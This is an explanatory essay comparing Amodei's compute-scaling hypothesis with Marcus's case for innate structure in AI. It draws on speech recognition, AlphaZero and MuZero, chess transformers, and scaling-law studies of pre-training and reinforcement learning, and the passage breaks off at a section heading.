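# Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis and Gary Marcus's case for innate structure

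## What did Amodei's 2017 document say matters in AI?

The "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis is the claim that progress in artificial intelligence comes from a few ingredients, chiefly computing power, data and a training goal that keeps working as everything gets bigger, and that clever methods matter much less. Dario Amodei, a physicist by training who now heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote it down around 2017, while he worked at OpenAI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, argues that intelligence also needs substantial structure before learning begins. Leah Hoffmann, who interviewed him for *Communications of the ACM*, traced his writing on neural networks to a 1992 monograph on language acquisition. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) estimated that roughly half a trillion dollars had gone into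 pure scaling, a premise he had long thought unlikely to succeed.

Philosophers and psychologists argued about this long before computers existed. Nativists hold that minds start with substantial innate machinery. Empiricists hold that the mind starts close to a blank slate and gets nearly all its knowledge from experience. Hardly anyone holds either view in a pure form. Empiricists accept that at least a learning procedure must be there at the start, and nativists accept that children learn the words of their own language. The two sides disagree about how much is innate and how specific it is. In a program, innate machinery means the algorithms, the formats for representing things, and any programmer-written knowledge that it has before it learns from experience.

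### Training and inductive bias

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015) gives the example of recognizing handwritten digits. A picture goes in as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, so a picture 64 pixels square becomes a list of 4,096 numbers. Each layer multiplies the list by a table of weights, applies a simple non-linear step (such as replacing every negative number with zero) and passes the result on. The last layer outputs ten numbers, the probabilities that the digit is a 0, a 1 and so on.

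At first the weights are random, so the answers are useless. In each training cycle, the network makes a prediction, a loss function measures the gap between the prediction and the right answer as a single number, and gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks that number. After enough cycles the network can classify digits that were not in its training data, although nobody has described to it what a 7 looks like. Researchers also use the broader term "objective function" for the score that training is meant to improve, whether an error to reduce or a reward to increase.

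Someone still has to decide how the layers connect, and that decision carries assumptions. An inductive bias is a learning system's built-in tendency to generalize in one way rather than another. Every learner needs some inductive bias, because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples. The standard example in image recognition is convolution, in which the network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Amodei and the other participants told Open Philanthropy that this amounts to assuming that if cat fur looks a certain way in one part of an image, it looks that way in the other parts too.

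A layer that connected each of 4,096 pixels to each of 4,096 outputs would have nearly 17 million weights to learn, while a convolutional layer that slides a single three-by-three filter across the same picture has nine. Even if it starts with random weights, a convolutional network isn't a blank slate, because its designer has built in the assumption that a pattern is the same wherever it appears.

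### From speech recognition to GPT-1

Amodei came to AI from biology. He told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he had wanted to understand intelligence by studying the brain, but came to think that building parts of it might be better. According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), he joined the Chinese search company Baidu in November 2014. Andrew Ng had a $100 million AI budget there, and Amodei's task was to help make the best speech recognizer he could.

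In *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei recalls that experts kept saying the field lacked the algorithms it needed. As a newcomer, he tried making the network bigger, adding layers, feeding it more speech data and training it for longer. He thought of these as independent dials, and turning each one up helped. He admits that he didn't measure things precisely in those days, and he assumed at first that the pattern was specific to speech recognition.

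*Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) published some measurements. Its speech recognition system replaced the usual hand-engineered pipeline, which had separate models for sounds, pronunciation and speaker, with one network that turned audio into text, though it still used a language model to help choose the final transcription. The word error rate on ordinary recordings was 29.2 percent with 120 hours of English training speech, 13.8 percent with 1,200 hours and 8.5 percent with 12,000 hours. Amodei and his colleagues summarized this as a fall of about 40 percent in the error rate for every tenfold increase in data. Larger networks also made fewer errors. In one family of models, increasing the number of weights from 18 million to 100 million lowered the error rate from 10.6 to 7.8 percent.

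The same paper also has evidence that clever design matters. Amodei and colleagues compared several Mandarin speech recognizers, each with about 80 million weights. On noisy speech, the shallow design got 15.4 percent of characters wrong. A deeper one, with an extra kind of convolution and a numerical trick called batch normalization, got 7.9 percent wrong. That cut errors by nearly half, somewhat more than using ten times the data did in English. The comparison across languages is loose, but it shows that design mattered in the experiments that led Amodei toward his hypothesis, and any version of the hypothesis has to account for that.

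In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Amodei described the remark that led him to generalize. Shortly before OpenAI started, he met Ilya Sutskever, a future co-founder, and almost the first thing Sutskever told him was that the models "just want to learn". Amodei took this to mean that a network with good data, enough room and no numerical problems will improve without anyone designing the improvement. He later saw the same pattern in the video game Dota and in robotics, which many people considered a counterexample. He argued that robot data is scarce, but that the curve looked the same within the data available.

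Amodei came to language last. In July 2017 he told Wiblin that OpenAI's agenda was reinforcement learning (training by reward for reaching a goal) across many environments. Around then his colleague Alec Radford was building GPT-1, a network that learned to predict the next word of a text. Amodei was struck that, with a little further training, the same network could take on very different tasks, such as translation or tests of logic. He told Patel in 2023 that getting the language model right was "halfway to everywhere".

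### Two recollections of one list

Amodei has never published the document, and he showed it to only a few people. He said in 2023 that this was partly because he had been reading about Leo Szilard, the physicist who kept his early nuclear work secret. Its contents are known only from interviews Amodei gave years later, after scaling had made him well known.

The document's exact date is unclear. In 2026 Amodei told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he wrote it in 2017, when GPT-1 had just come out. But according to Big Technology, OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018. In 2023 Amodei had said the document dated from around the time of the transformer paper, in which Google researchers introduced the network design behind today's language models, but he couldn't recall which came first. The dates are consistent if he meant when OpenAI had GPT-1's results internally,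 since he told Fridman he first saw them in 2017.

Amodei's confidence at the time is also unclear. He told Fridman that he became convinced between 2014 and 2017, but he told the investment firm a16z that the moment was GPT-2, in 2019. In Patel's 2026 interview, he said that in 2019 he still put the odds at about 50/50. He probably wrote the document more as a bet than as a settled belief.

He has recited its list of factors at least twice, and the versions differ.

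| As Amodei recalled it in 2023 | As he recalled it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Size of the model, and compute | Raw compute |
| Quantity of data | Quantity of data |
| Quality of data | Quality of data, and a broad distribution |
| (not named separately) | Length of training |
| Loss function | An objective function that can scale |
| Symmetries | (absent) |
| Numerical conditioning | Normalization or conditioning (two items) |
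| A seventh he had forgotten | (none forgotten) |

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Training one Deep Speech 2 model took tens of exaFLOPs, or three to six weeks on a single graphics chip. An exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations. Amodei and colleagues cut the time to three to five days by using 8 or 16 chips, which also let them try more ideas. Model size also falls under compute, because a bigger network does more arithmetic on every example. Training length partly does too, which may be why Amodei didn't list it separately in 2023.

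The hours of Baidu speech show the effect of the quantity of data, but not of its breadth. The Deep Speech team suspected that adding new speakers, microphones and background noises would help as much as adding hours, but they lacked the labels to check. Amodei later gave the example of GPT-1, which learned from a narrow body of literary text. Getting better at predicting that text didn't help it much with other kinds. For GPT-2, OpenAI gathered pages that Reddit users had linked to, and Amodei says the model then began to generalize.

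He also now describes network size, data and training time as dependent on one another, rather than as independent dials. He told Fridman they are like the reagents in a chemical reaction. If you add more of only one, the reaction stops when the others run out.

The objective function determines what a model is trained to do. Next-word prediction is a rich objective because so many abilities help with it. To continue "two plus two equals", a model needs arithmetic. To continue a story in which Chuck removes an object while Mary is out of the room, it needs some grasp of what Mary believes. Next-word prediction also needs no labelling, because the correct answer is already in the text. Reinforcement learning takes more thought because someone must design the reward. In 2023, Amodei told Patel that if scaling ever stalled and no architecture helped, he would suspect that next-word prediction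 was giving too much weight to common words and too little to the rare ones that matter most, for example in advanced programming.

Numerical conditioning sounds like housekeeping, and mostly it is. A deep network multiplies numbers through many layers, and if they drift too large or too small, training stalls. Batch normalization resets them on the way. For each value x in a layer it computes

γ · (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

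where the mean and variance come from the current batch of examples, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the network learns γ and β. At a fixed 38 million weights, Amodei and colleagues found that this lowered the error of their nine-layer English network from 10.8 to 9.5 percent. In their shallowest network it made things slightly worse, 14.4 percent against 13.6. That is about what one would expect of a trick that only clears a blockage: it helps where there is a blockage. Amodei's own example was Adam, a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight and often trains better than the plain kind.

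### Symmetries, and the removal of obstacles

The remaining item is symmetries, which Amodei listed in 2023 but not in 2026. A symmetry here is a change to the input that doesn't change the answer. For example, a cat moved to the left of the picture is still a cat, and convolution builds that fact into the network. Amodei said in 2023 that an architecture that ignores the right symmetries fails or is very inefficient.

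Symmetry is the one item on either list that a nativist could readily endorse. Compute, data and training time are quantities, and numerical stability is useful whatever the subject. A symmetry is a fact about the world that a person noticed and built into the model before training. That makes it innate structure, though far more general than a theory of grammar or of physical objects.

The original document probably included this item, since the 2023 version came with worked examples and people forget an item more easily than they invent one. Amodei said the forgotten seventh factor was something similar to conditioning, which may well be the second numerical item of 2026. Nobody can be sure of either point without the text. The retelling clearly changed, however. In 2026 Amodei said that all the cleverness and all the new techniques didn't "matter very much". He also called language models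 "much more like blank slates" than human brains because they start as random weights, although their wiring isn't random.

Amodei describes good architecture as removing obstacles, and his example is the LSTM (long short-term memory), a standard network for sequences before the transformer. An LSTM reads one item at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size, so it can use early information only if that information survives every step in between. A transformer can look directly at any earlier word within its context. Amodei said the LSTM cut the network off from the distant past, and that no amount of compute could get around this. When Patel suggested that algorithmic progress therefore meant removing artificial obstacles, Amodei replied that this was roughly how he thought of it.

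The idea of removing obstacles fits the transformer well, because the change gave the network access to more information. It is harder to apply to convolution, which helps by restricting what the layer can compute. A layer with all 17 million connections can compute anything the nine-weight filter can, and much more. If that extra freedom counts as an obstacle, then "removing an obstacle" no longer distinguishes Amodei's view from its rival.

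The hypothesis also risks becoming unfalsifiable, because any invention that works can be classed afterwards as an unblocking. Testing it requires a claim about how much inventions matter, and Amodei has supplied two relevant estimates. In 2023 he guessed that another invention on the scale of the transformer would speed progress up, but "probably not by that much". Two years later, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he estimated that better algorithms were cutting the cost of a given level of model intelligence about fourfold a year, while spending rose about tenfold. At that rate, the cost would fall sixty-four-fold in three years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that algorithms don't matter very much. He would reply that algorithms shift the curve relating spending to model quality, while spending moves a company along it,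 and that at any given moment more chips still buy a better model. That position is defensible, but it is milder than the slogan.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

Amodei says his hypothesis is basically the same as one that Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, published a little later. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) drew on seventy years of AI history to argue that breakthroughs come from search and learning, the two methods that keep improving as computation grows. Computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers work as if the supply were fixed, so they build in their own knowledge of the problem. This helps in the short term, but the gains then level off. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical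 methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning then relied even less on such knowledge.

Amodei's 2023 list included symmetries, but his 2026 list does not. Sutton grants that modern vision networks use convolution and certain invariances. Near the end of his essay, though, he names symmetries, along with space, objects and multiple agents, among the things researchers should not build in, because the world's complexity is endless and a program should discover it for itself. Amodei's 2026 list is closer to that advice than his 2023 list.

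Amodei and Sutton also differ over data. Most of the data Amodei scaled was human writing. In 2025 Sutton told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that language models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models, in some ways, another classic case of the bitter lesson. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, raises a similar doubt by asking whose knowledge the lesson is about. She also distinguishes a hard reading, that scale is all anyone needs, from a soft one, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation. Amodei's list of seven conditions doesn't fit the hard reading.

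In *Game over for pure LLMs*, Marcus called Sutton's essay truly great, but also overstated and fatally flawed. He took its thesis to be that progress has always come from scaling and never from hand engineering. Sutton's claim was weaker, since he allows that built-in knowledge always helps for a while. Marcus welcomed Sutton's doubts about language models but not his remedy, which was to lean on reinforcement learning. Marcus would put more weight on innate constraints and on neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules, though he thought it "quite likely" that AI needs some of both approaches.

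## What does Marcus think must be built in, and why?

Marcus has a specific list of things he thinks might have to be innate. He presented it in October 2017, the year Amodei says he wrote his document, in a debate at New York University with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers). He then made the case in a paper, *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018), which challenges what looked like the best evidence for learning from nothing, the game-playing programs of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind.

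### A formula for the starting point

Marcus writes cognition as a function of four variables:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

The first three terms are the kinds of innate machinery: algorithms (a), representational formats such as a grid, a list or a tree (r), and knowledge (k), for instance the expectation that a hidden object still exists. Each can be general or specific to one domain, such as language. The last term, e, is experience.

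In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be something minimal, such as a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. Everything else would have to come from experience. Marcus attributes roughly this view to John Locke, and he reads LeCun as wanting all three innate terms to approach zero.

Marcus argues that a (innate algorithms) and r (innate representational formats) can never be zero. For a, he cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Averaged over all possible problems, no learning algorithm predicts unseen cases better than any other, so a learner does well only where its inductive bias suits the problem. For r, he cites a 1992 paper by Stuart Geman and colleagues, and adds that the choice of format arguably matters more than the choice of algorithm. He has no comparable argument for k (innate knowledge). A convinced empiricist can accept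 both results, because they require only that a and r be greater than zero.

### Infants and other animals

Marcus uses evidence from biology to argue that more structure must be innate. More than 90 percent of our genes are active in the development of the brain, and the basic structure of a newborn's brain forms even without signals passing between neurons, the main route by which experience reaches it. Newborns can tell speech from closely matched artificial sounds. Late-term fetuses can tell upright faces from upside-down ones, though they have never seen either. Some animals walk within moments of birth, and newborn chicks can tell the movement of living things from other movement. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants begin with "core knowledge" of domains such as physical objects, because a child who couldn't pick out objects could hardly learn about them.

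Marcus and his colleagues ran the experiment closest to his own theory in 1999. They had seven-month-olds listen for two minutes to made-up syllables in a simple pattern, such as ABB ("la ta ta"). The infants then recognized the pattern in sequences made entirely of new syllables, so they can't have relied on memory for particular sounds. But seven-month-olds have already had plenty of experience, so the result is better evidence that the ability appears early than that it is innate. Later studies that found similar abilities in newborns are stronger evidence of innateness.

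Marcus admits that nobody knows exactly what the innate machinery is, or how much of it is specific to one domain. He also calls it an open empirical question whether a machine with human-level intelligence would need anything similar.

### Ten candidates

His list combines computational ingredients from his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* with conceptual ones from Spelke's work:

- representations of objects
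- structured, algebra-like representations
- operations over variables
- a distinction between types and tokens (dogs in general, and this dog)
- the ability to represent sets, places, paths, obstacles and lasting individuals
- a way to represent what an object can be used for
- continuity in space and time
- causality
- translational invariance (a pattern is the same pattern wherever it appears)
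- the ability to weigh costs against benefits

When the moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, pressed LeCun on the list, LeCun answered that none of the ten items need be innate and didn't suggest any others. Marcus points out that LeCun's most famous work, on convolution, built in the ninth item, and that LeCun justified this in 1989 by saying good generalization requires some prior knowledge of the task. Marcus suspects that his list is too short, and regrets leaving out time.

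Marcus thinks people learn the great majority of what they know, including that lighters start fires and shattered bottles leak. But he argues for a core of innate knowledge on the grounds that it narrows the range of hypotheses a learner has to consider.

### A network that can't copy odd numbers

"Operations over variables" is the most technical item on the list and the one Marcus has defended longest. Marcus (2020) explains it with an example in *The Next Decade in AI*. A network receives a four-digit binary number and has to output the same number. Its training examples, 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, are all even, so they end in 0.

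The network is a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer and each connection has its own weight. After training, it correctly copies even numbers it hasn't seen, such as 0110. But given 1111, it typically outputs 1110, and given 0011, it outputs 0010. People who see the same four examples answer 1111 and 0011.

The rightmost output unit fails. Its correct answer during training was always 0, so gradient descent pushed it toward 0 whatever the input. The rightmost input was also always 0. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the signal passing through it, so the weights leading from that input stayed at their random starting values. The other three output units learned to copy, but each learned with its own weights, so what they learned doesn't transfer to the fourth. Marcus reported in 1998 that adding layers, or more units per layer,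 doesn't help.

A person seems to learn the rule f(x) = x, where x is a variable that can stand for any number. According to Marcus, this takes four things: variables, values, bindings that attach a value to a variable, and operations that work on whatever value is bound. Ordinary software has all four. A processor's bit-shift instruction works on a number it has never handled because an engineer defined it for all numbers. Marcus concludes that this kind of symbol manipulation is the only known machinery that handles abstract knowledge reliably. Symbol manipulation doesn't explain learning, though, so he wants to combine it with neural networks.

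Marcus's conclusion is broader than the example supports. He grants that the result depends on how the problem is set up, and two small changes solve it. If the network receives the number as a single quantity, one unit computing wx + b can learn w = 1 and b = 0 from even numbers alone, and it will then copy odd numbers too. The designer can also keep the four digits but make every position share the same weights, as convolution does, so that whatever the network learns at the first three positions applies at the fourth. Neither change adds explicit symbols, but in both a person builds in the right assumption before training. The example is therefore good evidence that some innate structure is necessary, but weaker evidence that the structure must be symbolic.

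Marcus ends the 2020 paper with a four-step program:

1. Develop neurosymbolic systems.
2. Build large stores of knowledge on partly innate frameworks for matters such as space, time and causality.
3. Develop tools for reasoning with that knowledge.
4. Find better ways for a system to form and update cognitive models, its internal records of who and what is in a situation and how they are changing.

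### What DeepMind's programmers supplied

The games programs were a serious challenge to this view. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting with random moves. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess engine, after four hours of training, and lost no games in a 100-game match against it. Silver and colleagues described this as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate, with no knowledge of the game beyond its rules.

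AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network looks at a position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v. A tree search then explores possible continuations. In each of 800 simulations per move, it follows moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried often. The share of simulations that go to each move gives a second and better set of probabilities, π. When the game ends with result z (a win is +1, a draw 0, a loss −1), training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

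(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes a wrong forecast, the second penalizes move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The search is therefore used to train the network as well as to choose moves with it during play.

Marcus replied that programmers had built a great deal into AlphaZero. They wrote the tree search, which the system didn't learn. They also chose convolutional layers and supplied the board and the rules. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go, also exploited the fact that a Go position keeps its value when the board is rotated or reflected. Marcus thought these programs showed "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with". He compared them with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which started with only the screen, the score and the joystick moves, and had no tree search. He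 thought it plausible that the Atari system couldn't master Go, and inferred that AlphaGo owed part of its success to the additional structure.

There is little dispute about what was built into AlphaZero. Silver and colleagues published a list of its domain knowledge, which includes the grid layout and perfect knowledge of the rules. They didn't count tree search because they considered it general-purpose. In early 2018, Marcus lacked evidence about how much each part contributed. He predicted that DeepMind would be unlikely to do as well if it removed more of them. Researchers have since removed every part he named, though never all of them at once.

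### Removing the parts

Board symmetries were the first built-in feature to be dropped, in the AlphaZero paper that Marcus was already discussing. He noted that AlphaZero didn't use them for chess, where they don't hold. But Silver and colleagues also dropped them for Go, and AlphaZero still won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. They changed other things at the same time, so the match doesn't measure how much the symmetries helped, but it does show that a strong Go program can do without them.

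*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) then introduced MuZero, which searches without built-in rules. AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves and recognize the end of a game. MuZero uses a learned model for all three. One network turns the board into a list of numbers, a second predicts how a move changes that list, and a third uses the list to predict promising moves and the likely result. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go.

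MuZero learned from experience of a game that enforced the rules, rather than having them built in. The environment still told it which moves were legal in the current position and who had won. This still hurts Marcus's argument, because he had written that these programs depended entirely on programmers to embed the rules. He had also expected a system for both board games and Atari to need more innate machinery than either existing program. MuZero handled both, and beat the previous best system on 42 of 57 Atari games. It had less built in than AlphaZero but, because it kept the tree search, more than the old Atari program. Marcus answered in 2020 that "hair-splitters" might credit MuZero with an internal model of the world, but that such systems transfer too poorly to new circumstances to justify strong claims.

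Tree search has been the hardest part to remove. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million weights to play chess without searching ahead. It estimates the value of each legal move and plays the best one. Against humans in fast online games it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, though it managed only 2299 against other programs. They also ran a tournament between engines, with these ratings:

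| Program | Without search during play | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | 2299 | (none) |
| Stockfish 16 | (none) | 2711 to 2935, depending on time settings |

Search adds more than 400 Elo points to both AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. A 400-point lead means the stronger player should score about 91 percent. But Leela without search plays almost as well as AlphaZero with search, so a better network can make up for much of the lack of search.

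The transformer also learned from search. Ruoss and colleagues took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move, which produced 15.3 billion training examples and would have taken a single machine about 24 years. In Marcus's terms, search was no longer one of the program's innate algorithms (a), but its results were part of the program's experience (e). The program still relied on a hand-written generator of legal moves, and it used Stockfish to finish games it was overwhelmingly winning. Even with this help, it was still weaker than Stockfish.

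An experiment with MuZero tests more directly whether a network learns better when it is trained on the results of search. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's search-based training with a standard method that uses no search. The new version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. This supports Marcus on this point, though the evidence comes from only one game.

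Convolution was easier to replace. It suits Go, where local patterns matter, better than chess, where a queen can cross the board in one move. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a transformer for Leela that has no convolution and treats each of the 64 squares as one item in a sequence. Choosing moves without search, the small version of the model reached a rating of 2105, compared with 1620 for AlphaZero's network, using about an eighth of the computation.

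Marcus had written that he would be "astonished" if DeepMind matched its Go results in similar training time without convolution "or something doing similar work". The Leela result is about chess, and a transformer does some of what convolution does, since it applies the same weights to every square. Monroe and Chalmers also gave their transformer a way, suited to chess, of representing how squares relate to one another. In a test on small models, this raised the network's accuracy at predicting the right move from 57.4 to 59.3 percent, slightly more than the gain of about 1.5 points that doubling the model's size would have added.

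That decision was an unusual prior. Many transformers assume that nearby items matter most to each other, which is a poor assumption in chess because a bishop can attack from across the board. The new format dropped it and let the network learn how squares relate. After training, most of the network's attention heads (the components that select which squares to compare) had specialized in the moves of a particular piece. The designers supplied a suitable r, and the network learned the k from experience. Other versions of Leela have more built in. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes one with a built-in table of how piece movements connect squares, and *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) notes that the input format already contains the symmetry between White and Black.

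The most recent papers still support the importance of search in chess. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) names Stockfish 17 as the strongest chess engine, which combines traditional search with a neural network that helps evaluate positions. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a newer Leela network that plays at grandmaster level without search, but Leela's developers still used tree search to generate the self-play games they trained it on.

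So Marcus was right that AlphaZero wasn't a blank slate and that search was valuable. But he overestimated how much the programs needed the rules and symmetries of particular games, which researchers removed without losing strength. General algorithms and suitable formats proved harder to give up. We also learn little from these games about most of his ten candidates. Playing chess doesn't require knowing that objects persist or what people intend, and tree search isn't on his list, because he thinks people probably learn it. He conceded in 2018 that nobody had systematically tested which kinds of innate knowledge help across many tasks.

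### Where the two lists meet

Translational invariance is on Marcus's list, and it is also the standard example of the symmetries that Amodei named in 2023. Both men therefore accept some innate structure, but they disagree about how much and what kind. Marcus wants a system to start with objects, causes and variables as well as symmetries. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Marcus in a 2019 debate that convolution was acceptable because it takes only "three lines of code", but he worried about adding much more. Marcus replied that the size of the addition shouldn't matter, and that researchers should look for whatever set of priors best prepares a system to learn.

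## What do scaling results show about learning with little built in?

How much a designer has to build into a system depends partly on how much the system can get from data and compute instead. Amodei helped to measure this as a co-author of *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Marcus traces much of the enthusiasm for scaling to that paper.

### The power law for pre-training

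A scaling law is a measured formula relating a model's error to its size, data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues measured it for pre-training, the first phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights on web pages, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their measure of error, the loss, is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. When they made the best use of a compute budget C, the loss followed

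L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary.

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a reduction of 11 percent. At a loss of 3.0, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 5 percent. Ten times the compute lowers the loss to 2.67 and raises that probability to about 7 percent. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute.

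The trend held across eight orders of magnitude of compute. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few percent. This is good evidence for Amodei's view that details of design matter little, at least among transformers.

Nobody has a settled explanation for the law. Amodei guessed in 2023 that language contains a few common patterns and a long tail of rarer ones, so each tenfold increase in scale captures a bit more of the tail. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) cast some doubt on this in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*. They trained transformers to predict random walks on graphs, using data with no such long tail, and still found scaling laws.

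### What a better architecture adds

Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that Amodei says is cut off from the distant past. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones, as Amodei's account implies.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of small sizes and compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer for an easy target and 29 times as much for a harder one. Extending the curves to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. At 2023 budgets, even an early transformer, scaled the way Kaplan and colleagues advised, would be 352 times as efficient as the LSTM.

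Most other inventions had much smaller effects. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four later improvements to the transformer, including better normalization, the slope of the scaling curve barely changed. In their reconstruction of progress up to 2023, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72 percent of the total gain in efficiency, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from correcting a mistake in the original scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using extra compute mainly for bigger models, but later researchers found that model size and data should grow equally.

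So Amodei was right that most techniques matter little. He had also told Patel in 2023 that with an LSTM "the slope would be different". But the benefit of a better slope grows with the compute budget, which makes the transformer a large exception to his later remark that new techniques don't matter very much. The transformer also gives little support to Marcus's list, since it didn't need built-in knowledge of objects, places or causes. The largest factors are extrapolated from networks of at most 29 million weights to budgets thousands of times larger, and researchers have never tuned LSTMs at that scale.

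### From loss to abilities

A model's loss can fall without the model gaining a new ability. Amodei said in 2023 that the loss is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, but that it is very hard to say when a model will learn arithmetic or programming. He compared this to predicting the climate but not the weather on a given day. Abilities can seem to appear suddenly partly because of how people score the answers. For example, the probability of a correct sum may climb from one in a million to one in a thousand while the model still gets every sum wrong.

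Marcus made a related objection in 2022 and repeated it in his 2025 article on pure scaling. Kaplan and colleagues had shown that word prediction improves with scale, but he doubted that predicting words amounted to comprehension. He also pointed out that scaling laws are observations, like Moore's law about computer chips, and might stop holding.

The loss does predict some abilities. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pre-trained models of different sizes on human chess games, then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning (RL). The lower a model's loss after pre-training, the more puzzles it solved after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. They found a similar pattern in a language model trained on mathematics. This answers part of Marcus's objection, but only for average scores on tasks with checkable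 answers.

### Does reinforcement learning scale the same way?

In 2026 Amodei told Patel that RL was showing "the same scaling" as pre-training. Other companies had reported that scores on mathematics contests were log-linear in training, meaning that each tenfold increase in training adds the same number of points. Amodei said Anthropic saw this pattern on a wide variety of tasks.

The largest public study fits a different curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time on RL experiments, mostly in mathematics. They modelled the share of problems solved, R, as

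R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the S-shaped curve. If B = 2, close to the value they fitted for their own method, the model has made 90 percent of its possible gain at three times C_mid. At ten times C_mid it has made 99 percent, so going from there to a hundred times adds almost nothing.

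Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and it closely predicted the second half. They also found that different methods have different performance ceilings. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, which supports Amodei's inclusion of numerical conditioning in his list. A larger model also had a much higher ceiling, and passed the smaller one's score with a sixth of the RL compute. But some methods that looked better on small compute budgets were worse on large ones, so choosing the method still took research.

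A log-linear trend and an S-curve are hard to tell apart in the middle, where the S-curve is nearly straight. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both to two training runs and found the two curves almost indistinguishable. They then continued the runs to nearly twice the compute. The run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear forecast, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. Other regularities look more like those of pre-training. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in compute.

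Amodei's description is therefore accurate for part of the curve, but it doesn't show how far the gains continue. Gains on any fixed test have to stop eventually, because no model can score above 100 percent. A company can then move on to harder tasks, but the public experiments don't show how long that will keep working.

RL also depends heavily on what the model has already learned. AlphaZero could start from random moves, but Shen and colleagues note that a language model with random weights would almost never produce an answer worth rewarding. In their chess experiments, models trained on more human games also improved faster under RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had been very unlikely, and sometimes reinforced wrong ones. As a nativist would expect, RL for language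 models needs substantial prior knowledge, but that knowledge comes from human text rather than from a programmer.

### GPT-2 and Locke's hypothesis

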